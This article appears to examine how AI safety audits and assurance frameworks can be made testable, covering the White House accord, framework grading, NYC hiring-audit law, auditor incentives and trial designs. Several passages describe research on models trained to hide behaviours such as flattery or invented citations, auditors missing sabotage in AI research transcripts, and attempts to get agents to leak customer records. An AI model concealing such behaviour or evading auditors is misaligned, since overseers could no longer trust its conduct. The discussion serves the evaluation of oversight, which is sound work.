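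The auditors' job also changed slightly between September and December. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Watching a model for dangerous behaviour is a different job from checking whether a company's controls work, and a firm could be good at only one of them.

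The signatories also say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended. A survey could test this claim about trust. The mere fact that a company had hired someone would be a poor reason for confidence, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what that person finds.

The main criticism of the accord comes from Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, who says two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. A second auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that rules would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Firms that already hold accreditations would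 gain business from such rules, but the accord's wording plainly leaves room for these differences in rigour.

Ideological ties, as well as financial ones, can cast doubt on an auditor's independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. An evaluator with such ties might be too harsh, while one who hopes for repeat business might be too lenient. Because the accord doesn't define independence, a company can reject the first as biased and hire the second.

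### Grading the developers' own promises

An auditor looking for a record of a company's intentions would probably start with its safety framework, the document in which the company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

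For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so every company lost some marks for things that another developer had already promised.

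Stelling and colleagues say that their grades measure promises. They credit a company for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and for promising outside audits even if it picks incompetent auditors. They also give an example of a broken promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the model card that would normally contain them.

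The most worrying results for an auditor concern vague wording. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Many said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so an auditor can't show that they broke a commitment. xAI's draft framework did contain specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, released that August, no longer included them.

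The law may encourage vague promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promises to stop deployment at a stated error rate risks a fine, while one that promises to act "as appropriate" faces little risk. Counting only broken promises would then favour the companies that promised least, so anyone comparing developers should report how many checkable promises each made and how many it kept.

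The grades also have a reliability problem. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This can correct mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely independent scorers would agree, because the reviewers had already seen the scores they were checking.

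Small disagreements over scores could change the ranking. Meta's four group scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%, a gap of 0.75 points. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would add 25/65, or 0.38 points, so two such changes would close the gap. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses this, but an outside team should rescore G42's framework first.

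The study sets a good example for auditors by including the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anyone who can read the frameworks can show when a score is wrong, and an obvious mistake would embarrass the researchers. The claim that better frameworks reduce risk remains untested, and Stelling and colleagues state it as an assumption. Twelve companies are too few for a convincing test based on incidents, and the documents keep changing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they had graded.

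### What different depths of audit allow a reader to conclude

Even with clear criteria, an auditor who talks to a model for three weeks learns less than one who reads the company's records for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems.

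| Level | What auditors can examine | Example of a conclusion | What would show it wrong | What a reader has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, through its normal software interface, and a few documents | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Proof that the auditors did find such evidence | The company told the truth |
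| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | A second team gets different results, or finds a skipped step | The samples were typical, and the company wasn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 | Everything, continuously, for years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | One such run | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
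| AAL-4 | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has obeyed agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | One hidden breach | Nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

The fourth column, which isn't part of the proposal, shows that the example conclusions become easier to refute as the levels rise. The AAL-1 conclusion describes the auditors' search, so it would stay true even if criminals used the system for a novel cyberattack the following week. An auditor with the same access could take a bigger risk of being proved wrong by predicting that no outside team will get the system to complete more than 5 of 100 specified hacking tasks within six months. If a team got it to complete 12 in that time, the prediction would be refuted.

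Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The White House accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could presumably fulfil it with an AAL-1 audit and then announce that it had passed an independent audit, using the same words as a competitor that had passed a more thorough one.

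The levels are ratings, so two people should be able to assign the same level to the same audit. This looks easy for the highest and lowest levels but harder for those in between. An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to "a small number of months" and an AAL-2 audit takes at least "months", so a three-month audit fits both descriptions. The kind of access auditors get is a better guide, but a company might grant some of the access AAL-2 calls for and refuse the rest.

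Nobody has yet shown that audits at higher levels find more problems. To test this, a developer's board could approve planting 20 faults, such as a missing log, a skipped release check and a disabled filter in a test copy of a system. Separate teams would then audit the company, one at AAL-1 and the other at AAL-2. If the AAL-1 team found 6 faults and the AAL-2 team found 15, buyers would know that the more expensive audit found 9 more.

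Published audit results could also hide how strict an auditor is. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the results come out. That is good for safety, but if an auditor passes all 30 of its clients, a reader can't tell whether it found 200 problems that the clients then fixed or found none. Publishing the number and severity of the problems found would tell readers which happened without revealing technical details.

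Audit findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and its safety settings, and withdrawing or downgrading the certificate if any of these change. This would also stop auditors from blaming a later failure on an unspecified change at the company.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

SOC 2, one of the certificates already on sale, is an examination designed by the American accountants' body AICPA, mainly for companies that handle other companies' data. An accountancy firm checks the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

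In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses controls to meet the criteria, and an accountant tests them. For example, the company might require managers to remove former employees' access within one day. The accountant would pick 25 people who left and check when each account was closed. If the accountant's opinion was wrong, a second accountant could show that from the same records. Customers usually receive the report only under a confidentiality agreement, so outside researchers can't easily compare reports with later breaches. SOC 2 also wasn't designed to test whether an AI agent can be persuaded to give a stranger a refund.

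AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to cover such failures. AICPA and AIUC now offer it together with the established examination. According to Desai, the combination adds technical testing of agents, with new tests every quarter. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't require auditors to test any system. If a software update breaks a safeguard at a random time between tests, the failure will go unnoticed for an average of about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests, or six months with annual ones.

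How much a pass means depends on how many attempts the testers made and how many an attacker could make. Suppose testers try 300 times to make an agent reveal customers' records and never succeed. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. That may be acceptable for an agent that strangers rarely attack. But at that rate, someone who makes 10,000 automated attempts could succeed about 100 times, and real attackers may also be more inventive than the testers.

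A certificate that listed the attacks, the number of attempts and the highest success rate allowed would be easy to refute, since any customer with access to the agent could repeat the test. Researchers would also need a list of certified agents and a record of later incidents or insurance claims to check whether certification predicts fewer losses. Desai's account of the joint offering mentions neither published test results nor claims data. The claim that certified agents cause fewer losses can therefore be tested but hasn't been, and AIUC and its insurers are best placed to test it.

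### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried compulsory outside audits of AI, and it defined them better than the White House accord does. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

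The law even specifies a measure, so a second auditor with the same data should get the same number. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70.

But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70, or 0.30, and still comply. Publishing a bad ratio might invite a lawsuit under other anti-discrimination laws, which gives employers a reason to decide that they don't need an audit. The law leaves them room to decide this because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers make the first judgement about whether theirs do.

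For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use the public record to test a claim that the employer complies. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance".

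The city's own inspectors did not do much better. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the 17 might not survive a full investigation, but a gap this large means the finding depended mainly on who did the review. The department also relied heavily on complaints, which applicants have no reason to file if they don't know that software rejected them.

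The accord's auditors could run into the same problem. If a company decides which models and controls the audit covers, a clean report may only mean that the company left out the risky ones. The New York law would be easier to enforce if every large employer had to file a statement, including those that claim not to use a covered tool, because inspectors have nothing to check when an employer files nothing. Similarly, each company in the accord could list all its advanced models, including those it uses only internally, and state which ones the auditor examined.

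### What an auditor loses by being wrong

New York's fines fall on employers, not auditors. The accord also states no penalty for an auditor that approves a bad control. The auditor might lose its reputation if a disaster followed, but it can lose a client immediately by writing a harsh report.

Barring fees that depend on the result isn't enough to make an auditor independent, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Even an audit firm that worked for all six companies in the accord would exceed both limits if it had no other clients, since each company would provide about 17% of its fees if they all paid the same amount. Accountancy firms with thousands of other clients could easily stay below the limits, but they may also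 want to sell the same companies consulting or tax advice.

Experimental evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

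The White House could copy this by having the six companies pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector can put a probe into the same chimney, but the company would have to preserve the same model version, settings and documents for a second AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body, modelled on the US regulator of company auditors, that audits the AI auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. It could penalize bad audits before a disaster happens, provided that it rechecked the auditors' work and didn't only read their paperwork.

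Insurance would give the insurer a financial stake in estimating risk accurately. Suppose an insurer charges $30,000 a year for $1 million of cover because it expects 2% of certified agents to cause a full loss, for an average payout of $20,000 per policy. If the true rate is 6%, the average payout is $60,000, and the insurer loses $30,000 per policy before its other costs. An auditor who charged a flat $30,000 would keep the fee either way. The insurer has a reason to drop tests that don't predict losses, and it can identify them from its claims.

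This works only if the firm that sets the test bears the losses. An underwriting firm that earns commission and passes the risk to another insurer has less reason to be strict. Claims also take time to accumulate. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones led to a claim each year, an insurer would need about 1,140 agents of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It might then keep the result private, because competitors could use the figures to set their own prices.

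Insurers also care only about losses they have to pay for. If a biased program wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never find out, and so never sue. A policy that pays at most $50 million would cover 1% of the damage from a $5 billion disaster, so the insurer has little financial reason to distinguish that disaster from one a hundred times smaller. Insurers can also exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, want governments to decide which exclusions to allow, and to require explicit cover from developers that sell to the state. That would reveal what insurers charge for ordinary failures, but claims data would come too late for the catastrophes named in the accord, such as biological and chemical attacks.

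## Running your own test of a framework

If a framework is testable but untested, a buyer can test it without waiting for the publisher. A trial can take anything from two assessors and a few weeks to over a thousand organisations and at least a year. Asking the publisher for any results it already has is a sensible first step, because outsiders often can't look them up. One expert told Kim and colleagues that companies like McKinsey had an assurance process similar to theirs, but the researchers could find no public information about it.

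### Questions for the publisher

| Question | What an adequate answer contains |
|---|---|
| What result would show that the framework doesn't work? | A number, a date and a comparison group for each benefit the publisher advertises |
| How often do two assessors agree? | The full table of both assessors' ratings, and confirmation that they didn't confer |
| How many systems have received each rating? | A count for every level, since a framework that rates nearly everything the same can't help anyone choose |
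| What do assessors miss? | Results from systems with known faults, and from sound ones |
| What happened to the systems afterwards? | Dated ratings and later incidents for every system, including those whose owners dropped out |
| Who ran the tests? | Names, funding, and a plan written before the results came in |
| Which version did they test? | The version on sale, or a list of what has changed since |
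| May we test it and publish what we find? | Yes, in writing, with the scoring instructions |

"We haven't tested that" is a good answer if the publisher doesn't advertise the benefit in question. Testimonials, client numbers and lists of the experts who helped write the framework are not answers to these questions. A publisher may have to keep its clients' names confidential, but it can still give counts. Large buyers and regulators can ask the questions in a tender or a consultation, where refusing to answer has consequences.

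### A reliability trial

A reliability trial needs no cooperation from the publisher beyond a copy of the framework:

1. Choose systems at random from the kind you will actually have to judge. If you pick only excellent and terrible ones, agreement will look better than it would in practice.
2. Recruit two assessors of the sort who would do the job, not the people who wrote the framework.
3. Write down which agreement statistic you will use, the lowest value you will accept, and what you will do if the result falls short.
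4. Have the assessors rate every system separately, and collect both sets of ratings before they talk.
5. Calculate kappa and its margin of error, then go through the disagreements one by one.

Suppose that the assessors give the same verdict on 80% of the systems and would agree on 50% by chance, which makes kappa 0.60. The approximate margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / n) / (1 − 0.50)

where n is the number of systems. With 30 systems it is 0.29, so the true kappa could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.89. With 100 systems it is 0.16, and the range narrows to 0.44 to 0.76.

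How many systems you need depends on the minimum agreement you require. Besides the 0.80 for ratings that decide on deployment or compliance, Caban proposes 0.70 for scoring safety or bias and 0.67 for exploratory work. These are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to kappa when two assessors are about equally strict. The trial with 30 systems is too small to show whether the framework meets any of these minimums. The trial with 100 shows that it falls short of 0.80, but not whether it meets the other two. Reducing the margin of error to 0.10 would take about 250 systems.

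Researchers who can't get access to real systems can use the documents in *AIReg-Bench*, which are free to download. They are 120 extracts from the technical documentation of invented high-risk systems, such as exam monitoring and credit scoring. A language model wrote them, and legal experts mostly found them plausible. Three experts from a team of six then scored how well each extract complied with an article of the EU AI Act. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.65. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one of whom scored consistently low and the other consistently high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.79.

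The team kept both experts in its analysis because dropping people after seeing their scores can easily raise agreement artificially. An organiser who finds one harsh assessor and one lenient one should retrain them and repeat the trial on new systems. Written extracts also test only part of an assessor's work.

### A planted-fault trial

Two assessors can agree because they both overlook the same faults. To test assessors for this, someone has to know the right answers beforehand, as the assessor who planted wrong decisions in the housing office knew which ones were wrong.

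An organiser collects the files and test copies of 100 systems, picks 50 at random and plants one serious fault in each, such as a disabled filter, a missing safety test or test data that the developer also used for training. The organiser keeps the list sealed while the assessors apply the framework, and doesn't tell them how many systems have a fault. The assessors need to name each fault they find, because rejecting a faulty system for an unrelated reason doesn't count as finding the fault. If they find the planted fault in 40 of the 50 systems and raise an alarm about 5 of the 50 untouched ones, the miss rate is 20%, give or take 11 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate is 10%, give or take 8. The organiser should look into those five alarms, because an untouched system may have a real fault that nobody knew about.

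A good assessor might do just as well without the framework. A second group of equally experienced assessors should therefore examine the same kinds of systems using their own methods, so that the trial measures what the framework adds. If the true detection rate is 80% with the framework and 60% without it, each group needs about 80 planted faults for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

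The US Government Accountability Office tested a real certification scheme this way for its report *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its staff set up four fake companies and submitted 20 fictitious products for Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient goods. The scheme certified 15, rejected 2 and hadn't responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within 30 minutes.

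The details are more useful than the total because a scheme's managers can act on them without knowing the overall miss rate. The scheme required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. In two of those cases, GAO found the control effective because Energy Star chose the firm that did the checking. In another, the investigators got round a requirement by certifying that their product met a safety standard. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme began to revamp its certification process afterwards. The test didn't cover checks on products already in shops. It also included no genuine products, so a scheme that rejected every application would have got a perfect score.

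AI auditing tests can have the same gap. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model and had up to ten guesses at its behaviour. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. But every model had a hidden behaviour, so the published rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

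The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with the method that made the behaviours easiest to detect, and in 22.2% with the method that made them hardest. An organiser should therefore plant faults by several methods and report the results for each separately, because the choice of a single method can make the assessors look good or bad.

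False alarms matter most when faults are rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on both corrupted and honest research records. At one cut-off, the auditors flagged 51% of the corrupted records and 31% of the honest ones. If assessors did equally well on 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which had a serious fault, they would flag about 10 of the 20 faulty systems and 304 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 3% of their alarms would be right. A buyer should redo this calculation with the share of faulty systems it expects to meet, which may be far lower than the half that a trial might use.

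If a better measurement can reveal the real faults, you don't need to plant any. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues had independent engineers repeat pollution auditors' readings. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but the engineers found that 59% did.

### An outcome trial

A planted-fault trial can't show whether adopting a framework prevents harm, because assessors may find faults that nobody then fixes. Testing that requires comparing two groups of organisations. A regulator, an insurer or a company with many suppliers could recruit volunteers and draw lots to decide which half adopts the framework now and which half adopts it a year later. Recruitment should be easier because every volunteer eventually gets the framework.

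About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's surveys reported an AI incident. Suppose that the framework would cut the yearly rate from 8% to 4%. The number of organisations needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 sets the trial's error rates. If the framework has the assumed effect, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it (its power), and if the framework does nothing, the trial has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway (its significance level). For 8% and 4% the answer is about 550. Smaller effects and rarer incidents take many more:

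| Yearly rate without the framework | Yearly rate with it | Organisations in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 550 |
| 8% | 6% | 2,550 |
| 0.8% | 0.4% | 5,850 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

The 8% to 6% row also applies if only half of the first group really adopts the framework, because the group's average rate then falls to 6% instead of 4%. A trial with 550 in each group will probably miss that effect. Organisers should run a small pilot to find out how many volunteers follow through. They also need to count incidents the same way in both groups, because adopters may get better at noticing their own failures. Preferably, a panel that doesn't know which organisations have adopted the framework should do the counting.

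A trial can be much smaller if it measures something every system has, such as an error rate on a common set of test cases. Detecting a change of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out results are) takes about 63 systems in each group. Duflo and colleagues took this approach in the Gujarat trial, where they randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new audit rules and measured pollution at all of them. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

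The trial is good evidence that researchers can test an assurance scheme by its results. It can't show which part of the scheme worked, because the same plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together, with bonuses for accuracy in the second year. A test of an AI framework with 40 requirements would have the same problem. The publisher could credit the results to the whole framework but not to any one requirement, unless some organisations adopted a shorter version.

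### When serious failures are too rare to count

A defender of an untested framework can object that the disasters it exists to prevent are too rare for anyone to validate it by counting them. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that 60 systems with a good rating run for a year without an incident. If each system had a 5% chance of an incident that year, the probability of this result would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A clean record for 60 systems is thus compatible with an incident rate of about 5%, which would be terrible for software that sets drug doses. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 systems without an incident, and developers would have replaced many of the systems by the time anyone had observed that many.

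But if incidents are too rare to show that a framework fails, they are also too rare to show that it works, so a publisher who raises this objection can't cite a clean record as proof. The objection also doesn't apply to frequent failures, such as biased shortlists or wrong benefit decisions. For rare failures, testers can use several substitutes for counting disasters, but each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

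Near misses are more common than accidents, so a trial that counts them needs fewer organisations. If 30% of organisations have a near miss each year and the framework cuts this to 20%, the trial needs about 290 organisations in each group. Using near misses to judge whether a framework prevents disasters assumes that both have the same causes. A framework could eliminate hundreds of small errors by making staff double-check forms, but do nothing about the rare case where an agent deletes a hospital's records. Near-miss counts also depend on people reporting them, so a careful organisation that reports more can look worse than a careless one. Counting events that software logs automatically, such as emergency stops, avoids the reporting problem, but these events may still have different causes from disasters.

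Planted faults can be as serious as the organiser likes, because they sit in a test copy and can't hurt anyone. Using them assumes that assessors find real faults about as easily as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly to behave badly may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops by itself, in which case their detection rates are too high. Copying faults from real incidents makes the test more realistic, but it can't cover kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

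Incident reports pooled from many organisations give a larger sample, but they can be compared only if the organisations use the same definition of an incident, report most incidents and say how many systems they run. For example, if certified companies report 30 incidents across 1,000 systems and other companies report 60 across 3,000, the certified companies have fewer incidents but a higher rate, 3% compared with 2%. Incidents can also go unreported. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, New York City received only two complaints about hiring software in two years, far fewer than the potential problems that state auditors found.

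Researchers can work without the missing totals by using a case-control study, a design from medicine. They would collect 100 systems that failed seriously and 100 similar ones that didn't, then have assessors apply the framework to each system's records up to a date before the failure. If the framework would give a bad rating to 60% of the failed systems and 40% of the others, about 95 of each are enough to detect the difference. This assumes that the old records survive and that the assessors can't recognise a famous failure. Researchers don't have to wait for new failures, but the study can only test whether the framework predicts failures, not whether it prevents them.

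A buyer will usually learn the most from planting faults, since it can run the trial alone and the trial tests the assessors it might hire. Regulators are better placed to pool reports, because they can make reporting compulsory. None of these methods can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. A publisher can still make a narrower, testable claim, for example that assessors using the framework find at least 80% of the disabled safeguards in a test copy.

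### Using a framework that fails

A framework with an unreliable or uninformative score may still contain good questions. Reviewers can use it as a checklist to help them remember to ask, for example, who can switch the system off.

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, recommend this sort of limited use for free online tools that tell companies how the AI Act applies to them. They advise companies to treat the tools as a first orientation, not as evidence of compliance. Ten of the 12 tools they studied covered the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of the main duties that apply to such systems, such as data governance and human oversight. None visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. One chatbot classified the same system as prohibited when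 the chatbot ran on an older language model and as high-risk when it ran on a newer one. The study didn't determine the correct legal answer for every case, but tools that skip most of the duties can't show that a company has met them.

To use a framework that failed the test as a checklist, a company should answer each question with a document or a measurement and leave out the rating. A total doesn't show which items are missing, so two systems might each satisfy 38 of 40 items even though one lacks a training record and a glossary and the other lacks an off switch and any test for bias. The company should also keep the score out of contracts, bonuses and advertising, since people who need a higher score will find ways to get one. It needs its own measures and thresholds for the few failures that would do real damage.

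The trials can help shorten the list of questions. A question is worth keeping if assessors agreed on the answer and it led them to planted faults. A question that took a day to answer and led them to no faults could be removed, although 50 planted faults may not have included the kind it was meant to catch. If the publisher responds with a revised version, the buyer should test it on new systems, because the publisher may have fitted the revision to the old ones.
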